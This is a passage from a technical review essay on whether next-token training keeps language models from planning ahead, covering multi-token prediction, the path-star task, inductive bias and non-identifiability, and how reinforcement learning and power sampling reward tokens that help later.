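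Teacherless training was also much less reliable. The small GPT succeeded only on the simplest graph and Mamba on none, usually because they couldn't fit even the training examples. Both methods eventually taught a small transformer to add three-digit numbers, but it needed fewer examples with teacherless training than with ordinary training, and fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse.

The method has another limitation when used to generate text, because it chooses each token without knowing the earlier ones. This doesn't matter in the path-star task, where the prompt determines the whole answer. But in the earlier example with the texts Ax, Ay, Bz and Bw, a teacherless model would learn only that the first token is A 60% of the time and that the second is z 36% of the time. It would therefore write Az, which never occurs in the training text, about 22% of the time. Altogether,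 48% of its texts would be impossible combinations like this one.

### Predicting several tokens at once

A less drastic method keeps the true text in the input and asks the model to predict further ahead. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, added extra output layers, called heads, to a transformer. At each position, the first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on. All the heads work from the same hidden state. With $n$ heads, the loss is

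$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta^{(i)}(y_{t+i} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

where $P_\theta^{(i)}$ is the prediction of head $i$. After training, one can discard all the heads except the first and generate text in the usual way.

In the comments on the 2024 dialogue, Habryka cited this paper as basically what he had been talking about, though he said he had not read it in detail. A commenter disagreed, saying that predicting four tokens is an auxiliary training task that helps the model learn more or faster but doesn't change how anyone uses it. Habryka replied that this was just what he meant, since he wanted to "get feedback from future tokens into the next token objective".

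The commenter was right about what the method rewards. Gloeckle and colleagues call the method an auxiliary task, and all the targets are tokens of the true text. In the example with four texts, the second head would learn that x comes second 33% of the time and z 36% of the time. The first head would still do best by giving A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Raising B's probability because z is easy to predict after it would only increase the loss.

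In the same comments, Habryka described his own proposal as making the model predict several tokens "conditioning on its past responses". The heads don't do this, because no head receives a token chosen from another head's output. The choice of one token therefore can't make another head's prediction easier.

Habryka did have a point about the model's internal computation, because training with the extra heads directly rewards a hidden state for containing information about later tokens. Ordinary training also rewards this when later positions use the information through attention, but the reward can vanish if those positions have an easier way to predict their tokens, such as copying in the path-star task. On that task, a head that predicts two steps ahead can't simply copy the next point, because it hasn't yet received the point that comes before its target.

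So the extra targets can change which solution training finds without changing the best next-token probabilities. Gloeckle and colleagues found results consistent with this when they compared models with equal numbers of weights. Their largest model, with 13 billion weights, solved 12% more problems on one set of programming exercises and 17% more on another when trained to predict several tokens. The smallest models did worse with the method than without it.

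They also took a model trained to predict four tokens at once, removed its extra heads, and trained it to predict single tokens on programming contest problems. It did better than both a model trained on single tokens throughout and one that kept all four heads. The benefit therefore came from what the shared part of the network had learned.

The researchers found a similar effect in small models trained on children's stories. They gave the characters invented names of two tokens each and tested whether a model could supply the second token of a name it had already read. Below about 100 million weights, models trained to predict one token at a time were much worse at this than models trained to predict pairs, and some hardly learned it at all. Larger models learned it with either kind of training.

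The results for natural language were mixed. In models with 7 billion weights, training to predict two tokens at once made no difference on six multiple-choice tests, and training to predict four made the results slightly worse. Both versions improved summaries, though by less when the models had more training text. On school mathematics, the two-token model did better than the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but worse after 500 billion.

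### Later work on the path-star task

Other researchers have since found many small changes that make the path-star task learnable. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, proved that a transformer can in theory solve the task, and found that part of the difficulty comes from how the task presents the graph. Training on several questions about the same graph, each with a different goal, improved results for various models. A transformer in which every position can read the whole input, including later positions, solved the task consistently in some settings.

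Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, returned to ordinary language models, in which each position has access only to earlier ones. The model trained on newly generated graphs throughout, so it couldn't succeed by memorising examples. It still failed after 100 million graphs, even when each had only nine points. In such failures, the model gives every arm the same probability. With two arms, its loss on the first step stays at about 0.69 nats, although the lowest possible loss is zero. The obstacle in this version was therefore reaching the lowest loss, since the model didn't fit its training data.

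Small changes to the input or training allowed the model to learn the task on small graphs. One was to list each arm's arrows in order, though still mixed in with those of other arms. Another was to hide some of the true path from the model during training, or replace some of its points with random ones. A third was to train the model to predict the remaining points as a group, or rank them by when they come up. Most of these methods became less reliable as the graphs grew, over a range of two to five arms and paths of five to 15 points.

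Frydenlund argues that copying isn't the only cause of the failure, and that one can teach the task without preventing copying. On this account, learning the task depends on whether training includes easier parts of the same problem. When the program hides the 5 in the path 7 5 1 8, for example, the model has to find the 1 from the goal, which is part of what it needs to find the 5.

Frydenlund concludes that the original claim against next-token training is unfounded, or at least extremely limited. The experiments with hidden points weakly support this, because hiding part of the answer is a milder version of teacherless training, which had already worked for Bachmann and Nagarajan on some graphs. Replacing points with random ones also resembles scheduled sampling, which is harmless here because the prompt determines the answer. The result with the reordered arrows is more persuasive. It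 shows that teacher forcing alone doesn't make the task unlearnable, since the model learned it with the whole answer in its input.

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed only the training text. In some examples, they copied a later part of the path and inserted it before the first step, between two special markers. They left the other examples unchanged and used ordinary teacher forcing on all of them. On graphs with paths of five points, accuracy rose to 100%, even with 20 arms, where the same model had scored 5% when trained without the insertions. The model didn't have to generate an insertion itself to reach this accuracy.

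On paths of ten points with two arms, the model still scored only 50% when it answered directly. The best version reached 91% when the researchers supplied the opening marker, which made the model write a later part of the path first. These tokens helped the model with the ones that followed, but it wrote them by imitating examples into which the researchers had inserted such tokens.

The same method helped with a less artificial task, tracing the steps of a standard algorithm that finds groups of connected points. Accuracy on the hardest version reported rose from 27% to 48%.

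### Does this happen with ordinary text?

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that next-token training does miss distributions that the model could represent. They give the example of a story in which two friends, Alex and Bob, fight an evil king. Bob suddenly turns on Alex and loses. As he dies, he explains that he was a double agent and failed on purpose. The writer had to have this explanation in mind when writing the betrayal, but a teacher-forced model reads the betrayal before it has to predict the explanation. It might learn to explain what has already happened without learning to set up events that it will explain later. Its own stories would then have arbitrary twists followed by contrived reasons.

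They did not test this conjecture. They also acknowledge that they have not shown the failure in very large models, and that it is unclear whether it extends to everyday text generation.

Experiments on planning inside models suggest that next-token training does not generally prevent models from learning to plan ahead. A Qwen-3 model usually wrote "an" when "accountant" was to follow, and Gemma-2-2B prepared for later tokens on some coding tasks even without instruction tuning. In both cases, a later token affected an earlier one, a kind of dependence that models fail to learn on the path-star task.

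Frydenlund's account suggests a reason for the difference, though nobody in these studies tested it on ordinary text. The path-star task has one difficult choice, random numbers for names, and no easier version to practise on. Ordinary text has many easier versions, so a model can learn to look one word ahead from "an accountant", and a few words ahead from common phrases, before it has to deal with a whole sentence. Some texts also include their later content early, as a scientific paper does in its abstract, which resembles the insertions that Thankaraj and colleagues added by hand. A model has fewer such aids for learning a twist that a novelist prepares two hundred pages in advance, so Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture is most plausible for long fiction.

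## Can models with the same output probabilities have learned different things?

Models with the same output probabilities can have learned different things, because the training text doesn't determine how a model treats unfamiliar contexts or how it computes its probabilities. The learner's inductive bias determines both, and the method of computation matters if someone trains the model further.

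Suppose every training text consists of two numbers and an answer, such as "3 8 8" or "2 5 5", and the second number is always larger than the first. One model learns to repeat the second number, and another learns to repeat the larger number. A million samples after the prompt "3 8" wouldn't distinguish them, because both always write 8. After "9 4", the first model writes 4 and the other writes 9. Sampling whole texts wouldn't reveal this difference, because both models have also learned that the second number is larger and never write "9 4" themselves, so someone has to put it in the prompt.

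### Prompts that the training text rules out

In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) call this problem non-identifiability, because even unlimited training text doesn't identify a single model. They argue that low loss therefore can't explain some of the most useful abilities of language models, and give three cases.

One experiment uses strings like "aaabbb", which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the rule about order, but a model can still make the numbers match by adding two b's. No training string begins this way, so the model's continuation has no effect on the loss.

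Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on these strings and gave them eight-letter prompts that broke the rule about order. They also trained some models with an extra loss on such prompts, which taught them either to match the numbers or not to.

| Training | Loss on ordinary strings | Numbers match after a broken prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Extra examples where the numbers match | 0.0199 | 83% |
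| Extra examples where they don't | 0.0223 | 0% |

The losses are nearly equal, so nobody could have predicted the last column from them. Only the ordinary models are evidence about inductive bias, since the others had extra training data. Reizinger and colleagues compare the 43.7% with a chance level of zero, measured on untrained networks. This baseline is weak because a network that has learned to end its strings with a run of b's might sometimes match the numbers of a's and b's by accident.

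### Differences too rare to affect the loss

Few prompts are impossible in ordinary text, but many are extremely rare. Suppose one training text in a million has the larger number first, as in "9 4 9". A model that repeats the second number might give the correct answer a probability of 0.001 there. This adds 6.9 nats to its loss on that text, but only 0.000007 nats to its average loss. The other model now has a lower average loss, but the difference would be too small to detect among the model's other errors.

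The second case applies this idea to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Earlier researchers had proved that, for a certain mathematical model of text, a perfect predictor learns in context if it gets enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues construct a distribution that differs from the original only after prompts with exactly $n$ examples, where some probability is moved from the best answer to the second best. If these answers had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they would end up just below and just above 0.5. Greedy decoding would then always give the wrong answer, and plain sampling would give it about half the time.

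If $\delta$ is the gap between the two new probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original distribution $p$ and the altered one $q_n$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_n) \le \log\frac{2}{1-\delta} \cdot c^{\,n}$$

for some number $c$ below 1. The factor $c^n$ limits how often text contains a prompt of this form. With $c = 0.5$, twenty examples and a tiny gap, the loss on a whole text rises by less than a millionth of a nat.

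This proves that a low loss doesn't guarantee in-context learning, but it doesn't show that training would ever produce such a model. The altered distribution is also contrived. For example, the model could answer correctly after nineteen examples and fail after twenty.

### The same outputs from different weights

In the third case, the models agree in every context but have different weights. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights gives the same outputs with weights 1 and 1 as with weights 10 and 0.1. Suppose we train both versions to double their input, taking one gradient step of size 0.01 on half the squared error for an input of 1. The weights 1 and 1 both become 1.01, so that version now multiplies by 1.02. The weights 10 and 0.1 become 10.001 and 0.2, so that version now multiplies by 2.00.

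For evidence from language models, Reizinger and colleagues cite Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. These were masked language models, which fill in a hidden word using the words on both sides. Liu and colleagues trained them on artificial text from a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then used a linear probe on the hidden states to classify parts of each sentence's grammatical structure:

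| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an extra goal of harming such tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is an imaginary model whose internal representation is just the list of correct output probabilities. It has a perfect loss but the worst results on both tasks. A linear probe could therefore get information about the grammar from the ordinary network's hidden states that it couldn't get from the probabilities alone.

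Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. In one comparison, the smaller network's accuracy was 40.4% and the larger one's was 50.5%. Reizinger and colleagues describe this as a difference after fine-tuning (further training on a new task), but it comes from a linear probe, which leaves the network's weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues do also report differences after fine-tuning.

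Liu and colleagues attribute this to training's tendency to find flat solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Even a perfect model can't predict every word, so random differences between batches of text keep moving its weights after the loss has stopped falling. They prove that, under certain conditions and with very small training steps, this movement leads towards flatter solutions with the same loss. In their experiments, accuracy on the new tasks kept rising after the loss had levelled off, and flatter models tended to do better. They prove a link between flatness and accuracy for a simple language of brackets, but otherwise show only a correlation.

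Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models in a family that includes next-token predictors can come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss and still have dissimilar internal representations. They also define a different measure of distance between output distributions, under which models with close distributions must have similar representations.

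### When only the outputs matter

If two language models give the same probabilities in every possible context and nobody changes their weights, a user can't distinguish them with any prompt or decoding rule. These differences are then irrelevant to anyone who only uses the models' outputs. Different internal computations can also produce the same behaviour. For example, two networks could find the larger of two numbers by different methods and always give the same answer.

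But the objection holds only for the kinds of prompts tested. Two models may agree on a thousand prompts like "3 8" and still differ when a user types "9 4". The objection also fails when developers continue training, as they usually do with chatbots, because models with the same outputs can respond differently to the same new examples.

### Changing the learner and keeping the text

Researchers can measure inductive bias by training different learners on the same text and comparing them in new contexts. The learners can differ in architecture, training algorithm or random seed.

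*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment with a's and b's to six artificial languages and five architectures. In one language, every string starts with b and contains an even number of a's. The researchers gave the models prompts that started with a and checked whether the completed strings still had an even number of a's. The LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, succeeded 86% of the time, Mamba 59% and the transformer 45%. Chance was 50%. Their losses on ordinary strings were almost identical, between 0.274 and 0.277.

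This isn't a clean measurement of inductive bias in the strict sense, because the architectures also differed on ordinary prompts. The LSTM followed the rule on those prompts 93% of the time and the transformer 39%, so the LSTM had learned the language better despite the similar losses. Mészáros and colleagues also reported the lowest loss and the highest accuracy from each training run, which may come from different points in training.

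The transformer's average comes from five seeds that varied widely. The standard deviation was 46 percentage points, which is possible only if some runs followed the rule almost every time and others almost never. The transformer did better than the other architectures on the four more complex languages, so no architecture had a bias that suited every language. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that a rational learner should extend the simplest rules that fit its training data. Consistent with this, a transformer trained on strings like "aaabbb" learned the easier of the two rules before it learned the whole language.

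*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on ordinary text, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the runs used the same text, but each started from different weights and saw the documents in a different order. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across runs, except for two runs of the largest model in which the loss suddenly jumped during training.

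The individual answers varied more. On two sets of science questions, agreement between runs with different seeds ended at about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally common answers, two runs would choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, directly compared the next-token probabilities of five of the ten seeds at each size. The runs became more alike until about step 256, while they were learning how common each token is. They then became less alike until about step 2,000, as they started to use context, even though each run kept getting closer to the distribution of the training text.

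Two models that start with the same output probabilities can both become more accurate and end up with different probabilities. Suppose the correct probability of a token is 0.5, and both models give it 0.2. If one later gives it 0.4 and the other 0.6, both are closer to 0.5.

After step 2,000, runs of the larger models slowly became more similar again, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, the runs Fehlauer and colleagues examined ended further apart than they had started. This fits the argument about rare contexts, since the training text gives the least information about them. But none of these models had reached the lowest possible loss, so some of the disagreement comes from imperfect learning rather than from different solutions that are equally good. The sample was also only 4,662 tokens, and the five runs of the largest model included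 one of the two outliers. The results may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

### Changing the language and keeping the learner

Researchers can also train the same kind of network on different languages to see which it learns most easily. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) did this in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* by reordering the words in about 200,000 English sentences. They used only reversible schemes, such as writing each sentence backwards or moving all the even-numbered words to the front. Each version therefore has the same total entropy as the original, and a perfect predictor would have the same loss on all of them.

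The reordering does change how much the nearest words reveal about the next one. Someya and colleagues measure this with $m$-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next symbol $y$ given only the previous $m-1$ symbols $c$:

$$H_m = -\sum_{c} P(c) \sum_{y} P(y \mid c) \log P(y \mid c)$$

With $m = 4$, local entropy was 2.92 for the original sentences, 2.98 for the reversed ones and 4.60 for the completely shuffled ones. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers on 124 versions of the text and measured the loss on new sentences. The loss rose steadily with local entropy, which accounted for about 92% of the variation in loss in both architectures. The correlation was also positive for 225 randomly generated artificial languages.

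A finite set of sentences fits many distributions over the sentences it doesn't contain. These networks apparently learn a better one when nearby words are informative. Someya and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational and that they have not found how local entropy affects learning.

With a language invented for the purpose, researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the correct ones. Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, wrote out the numbers from zero to two million in English words. They drew samples from several known distributions over these numbers and trained a small network similar to GPT-2 on each. The table gives their estimates of the divergence between the model's distribution and the correct one, where zero is a perfect match:

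| How likely each number is | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Rises steadily with the number | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Rises and falls in a cycle of ten | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Rises and falls in a cycle of three | 0.688 | 0.732 |

The model can learn the cycle of ten from a number's last word, since "twelve" and the "two" in "thirty two" both indicate a final digit of 2. The cycle of three depends on the remainder after division by three, which can't be determined from any single word. Numbers with a remainder of 1 were about 14 times as likely as those with a remainder of 2, but the model gave them all about the same probability.

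This is not strictly inductive bias, because the two solutions don't fit the data equally well. Learning the cycle would have lowered the loss by about 0.3 nats per number, according to the formula for this distribution. Like the models on the path-star task, the network didn't learn the better solution. Ranga and colleagues didn't test whether the network could have represented it.

They also found an error that looks more like inductive bias. Even when all numbers were equally likely in training, the model gave too much probability to short numbers such as "one", "ten" and "twenty". These words also occur inside many longer numbers. Because many numbers in training end in "and one", the model apparently becomes too likely to stop after "one" when it is the first word. The number one makes up only about one two-millionth of the training distribution, so the loss hardly corrects this error.

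Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, deliberately changed the bias of networks the size of GPT-2 by training them on artificial languages before training them on Wikipedia articles in English, Japanese or Basque. One artificial language consisted of nested pairs of brackets. In another, the pairs could cross, so a bracket could close before one that had opened inside it. There were also two simpler languages. One consisted of random tokens, and the other of random passages that each appeared twice in a row.

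Crossing brackets prepared the networks best for all three human languages, followed by nested brackets, repeated passages and random tokens. Replacing just 1% of the nested text with crossing brackets significantly improved the results. The artificial languages shared no vocabulary with the human ones, so the networks must have carried over something more general than words.

What counts as inductive bias depends on the stage of training being studied. If a model learns from its training text to restate problems one time in ten, that habit is part of its learned distribution. It is also part of the model's inductive bias in any later training.

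## Does reinforcement learning teach models to write tokens that help them later?

Reinforcement learning can teach this because it scores texts that the model has written itself. If restating a problem leads to more right answers, reinforcement learning makes the model restate more often, which next-token training would not do. In experiments, useful but rare habits quickly become common. It is less clear which of these habits cause the improvement, and researchers disagree about whether the training teaches a model anything it couldn't already do.

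### One reward for the whole text

Suppose a program gives each text $y$ a reward $r(y)$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's average reward on the prompt $x$ is $J(\theta) = \sum_y P_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$. By the chain rule, the logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\left[(r(y) - b)\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right]$$

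This is the policy gradient. The baseline $b$, usually the average reward, makes the gradient less noisy without changing it on average.

Reinforcement learning uses the same sum over tokens as next-token training, but the model wrote the tokens instead of taking them from the training text. It multiplies the whole sum by a single number, the advantage $r(y) - b$, so the first token of a text gets credit for a right answer a thousand tokens later.

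In the restatement example, a model that has learned the writers' habits restates 1% of the time. It is right 90% of the time after a restatement and 50% of the time without one, so its average reward is 0.504. The expected advantage is 0.9 − 0.504 = +0.396 for restating and 0.5 − 0.504 = −0.004 for not restating. A policy-gradient step therefore makes restating more likely, even though hardly any writers do it.

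The score from a single text is a noisy measure of whether a passage helped. A restatement that happens to precede a wrong answer gets −0.504, and a pointless remark in a right answer gets +0.496. Over many samples, the pointless remark's scores average out to about zero, because it is equally common in right and wrong answers.

Progress is slow at first, because the model seldom produces the thing that deserves the credit. If each step moves the log-odds of restating by the gradient, and the accuracies stay fixed, the model needs about 270 steps to go from restating 1% of the time to 50%. Nearly half of those steps go on the climb from 1% to 2%. (A larger step size would shrink both numbers.)

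Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, give the distribution that such training aims for:

$$p_+(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If only the choice of whether to restate can change, the same formula applies to that choice, with each option's average reward in place of $r(y)$. The best rate of restating is then 1.5% with $\beta = 1$, 36% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 97% with $\beta = 0.05$. So the incentive exists at any penalty strength, but a strong penalty can leave it with little effect.

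### How quickly a rare habit spreads

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that closely resembles this example. A small transformer read a row of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, and had to output their product. The training text mixed short answers, which gave only the product, with long answers, which worked it out one number at a time. A model can easily learn from the long answers, but learning to give the product in one step would take an unrealistic number of examples.

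When 25% of the training answers were long, a model trained on next-token prediction wrote long answers 25% of the time under plain sampling. Its long answers were right and it guessed on the rest, so its accuracy was 62.5%.

Under greedy decoding, the same model always gave short answers and did no better than guessing. This happens because a long answer starts by copying the first number in the row, and a short guess matches that number half the time. After a matching first token, the answer is long with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375), or 40%, so the model is more likely to end the text than continue it. Greedy decoding writes a long answer only if long answers make up more than a third of the training text, and the experiments showed the same threshold.

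Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers. After relatively few additional sequences, accuracy under greedy decoding rose to 100%, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50. The model now usually wrote the earlier tokens that make the last one easy to get right, which it had previously done in only a minority of answers.

One method the researchers tried trains the model on its own correct answers. The filter keeps all the long answers but only half the short ones, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, long answers would be in the majority after seven rounds. For a simplified model, the researchers prove that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against long answers. They also found that when reinforcement learning started too early, answers could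 get longer without becoming accurate, so length alone is poor evidence that the extra tokens are useful.

Habryka guessed that a few hundred to a thousand examples might teach a model to keep repeating its problem. This is plausible if the model already restates the problem occasionally. At a rate of 1%, a thousand samples contain about ten restatements, and nine of them lead to right answers. If the rate were one in a million, a thousand samples would almost certainly contain none, and the reward would have nothing to strengthen. Tsilivis and colleagues didn't test Habryka's situation, where the problem drops out of the context window.

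### Which new habits help

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model, meaning one that has had only next-token training, with a version that they trained further by reinforcement learning. The base model was Qwen3-4B-Base. The training method was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. They tested both on 120 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, with 16 answers to each problem:

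| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 10.0% | 19.3% |
| Average length in tokens | 3,248 | 6,504 |
| Uses of "Wait" per answer | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Different openings among 16 answers | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Different final answers among 16 | 9.4 | 8.0 |

"Wait" often marks the start of a check, so checking seems to have become much more common. To find out which changes matter, Zhang and colleagues altered the base model's text while it was writing:

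| Change to the base model's text | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Begin with "Alright", and use the base model's own top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ | 14.7% |
| Use the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ | 18.4% |
| Insert "Wait" whenever a new heading follows a formula | 4.5% |

The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", which has no mathematical content, raised its score by 3.2 points, about a third of the improvement from training. The word may lead the model to imitate people who think aloud, though the experiment doesn't test this. The rise is larger than the spread between repeated runs of the base model, which scored between about 8.2% and 10.3%, but forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

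When the base model used the trained model's top token wherever the two disagreed, it recovered 90.5% of the trained model's improvement, though this affected only about 4% of positions. The base model continues from text that includes each borrowed token, so a few of them can change the rest of the answer. The answers also became almost as long as the trained model's.

Inserting "Wait" by rule made the answers worse. In another version, the program forced the word whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 answers that received six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model uses the word about as often and does better, so the benefit must depend on where the model checks its work and what it writes next. In a sample of successful answers, most of the borrowed tokens just changed the wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or similar words.

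Reinforcement learning produces tokens that improve what comes later, and most of them are inconspicuous. The tests of openings and inserted words used only one pair of models, and the researchers did not count restatements.

### Does the training add new abilities?

A rival explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model produce more reliably what it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. They compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They ran similar comparisons on programming and problems with images.

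The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of math problems, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one training run, the model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

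Two invented problems show how both can happen:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Training moved probability towards the solution that was already fairly common and away from the rare one. The trained model can still solve problem B, but it will usually fail to do so in 256 attempts.

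With so many attempts, a model could guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the working by hand for some of the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one solution with valid working for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right. The results were similar on programming problems, where the tests are difficult to pass by guessing.

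They have less evidence for their stronger claim, that the base model already contains all the trained model's lines of reasoning. The base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but the researchers checked this on only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. They also sampled at temperature 0.6 with a nucleus threshold of 0.95. This rules out any answer that needs a token outside the nucleus, even if the learned distribution includes that answer, so their results describe the models together with this decoding rule.

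Pass@k is also a poor measure of whether training rewards helpful tokens. The model from the restatement example restates its problem 1% of the time, so it would do so two or three times in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise that rate to 97%, yet pass@256 would barely change. The increase would still come from the incentive that next-token training lacks. In the 2024 dialogue, dxu took a similar view of abilities, saying that if fine-tuning can bring out a dangerous ability, one may as well say that the base model had it all along.

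Whether an ability counts as new after training depends partly on how many attempts the base model is allowed. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million, so 256 attempts would have only a 0.15% chance of including a correct solution. If practice on shorter problems raises the accuracy per step to 90%, the model solves the ten-step problem 35% of the time. The base model could already get each step right some of the time, but no realistic number of samples would have shown that it could solve the whole problem.

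This is one way training on easier problems first could produce a real gain. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. Zhang and colleagues treat the question as unresolved and cite work on both sides, including *ProRL* (2025), which claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what models can do.

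Yue and colleagues found that one method, distillation, did raise pass@k at every number of attempts they tried. In distillation, a model learns from the long solutions of a stronger one. This is next-token training on better text, so a teacher-forced model can acquire useful habits quickly if the text already demonstrates them.

### Sharpening the base model without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model's distribution, one could sharpen it directly instead of training. Karan and Du (2025) did this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the probability of each whole text to the fourth power and rescaling. This applies a temperature of 0.25 to whole texts rather than to individual tokens, so it favours tokens that lead to probable texts.

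Exact rescaling is impractical, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens with the base model at a low temperature. It then picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there. It is more likely to keep the new version if that version's sharpened probability is higher than the old one's, after correcting for how likely the model was to propose each. After ten attempts, the program moves on to the next block.

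They tested this power sampling on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GPQA (198 multiple-choice science questions). The reinforcement learning in the last column used only mathematics problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
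| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling gave the Qwen model 87% of the improvement that reinforcement learning did, without changing its weights. Low temperature alone gave 67%, so most of the benefit didn't require look-ahead. The same comparison on Phi is less informative, because reinforcement learning hardly improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming.

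Power sampling and reinforcement learning can reach the same score in different ways. Power sampling favours texts that are probable as a whole, while reinforcement learning favours texts that earn a reward. In the restatement example, where the four possible texts have probabilities of 0.9%, 0.1%, 49.5% and 49.5%, reinforcement learning would raise the rate of restating above its original 1%, while power sampling would cut it to about one in 18 million.

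Power sampling can also favour restating if restating makes the rest of the text predictable. Suppose the answers without a restatement came in a thousand equally likely wordings, while right answers after a restatement always had the same wording. Power sampling would then restate 87% of the time. Habryka said a transformer won't output an improbable token to make later tokens easier to predict, but here the decoding rule does something close to that. It favours predictable text, which in mathematics is often, though not always, correct.

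Tan and colleagues prove that, among large collections of text sampled from a model trained on human preferences, those with higher average reward tend to have lower average probability under the original model. This follows from the formula for $p_+$, which makes the log-probability under the trained model the sum of the original log-probability, the scaled reward and a constant. The average of this sum is nearly the same for all large collections, so a higher average reward is offset by a lower average log-probability under the original model.

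Power sampling also takes much more computation than ordinary sampling, generating about 8.84 times as many tokens on MATH500. Later methods reduce the computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues found much smaller benefits from power sampling with newer models. On MATH500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning for three models. Part of the difference from the earlier results comes from their baseline, ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution. On AIME, power sampling did no better overall than greedy decoding. It also raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, as one might expect from a method that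 favors probable text.

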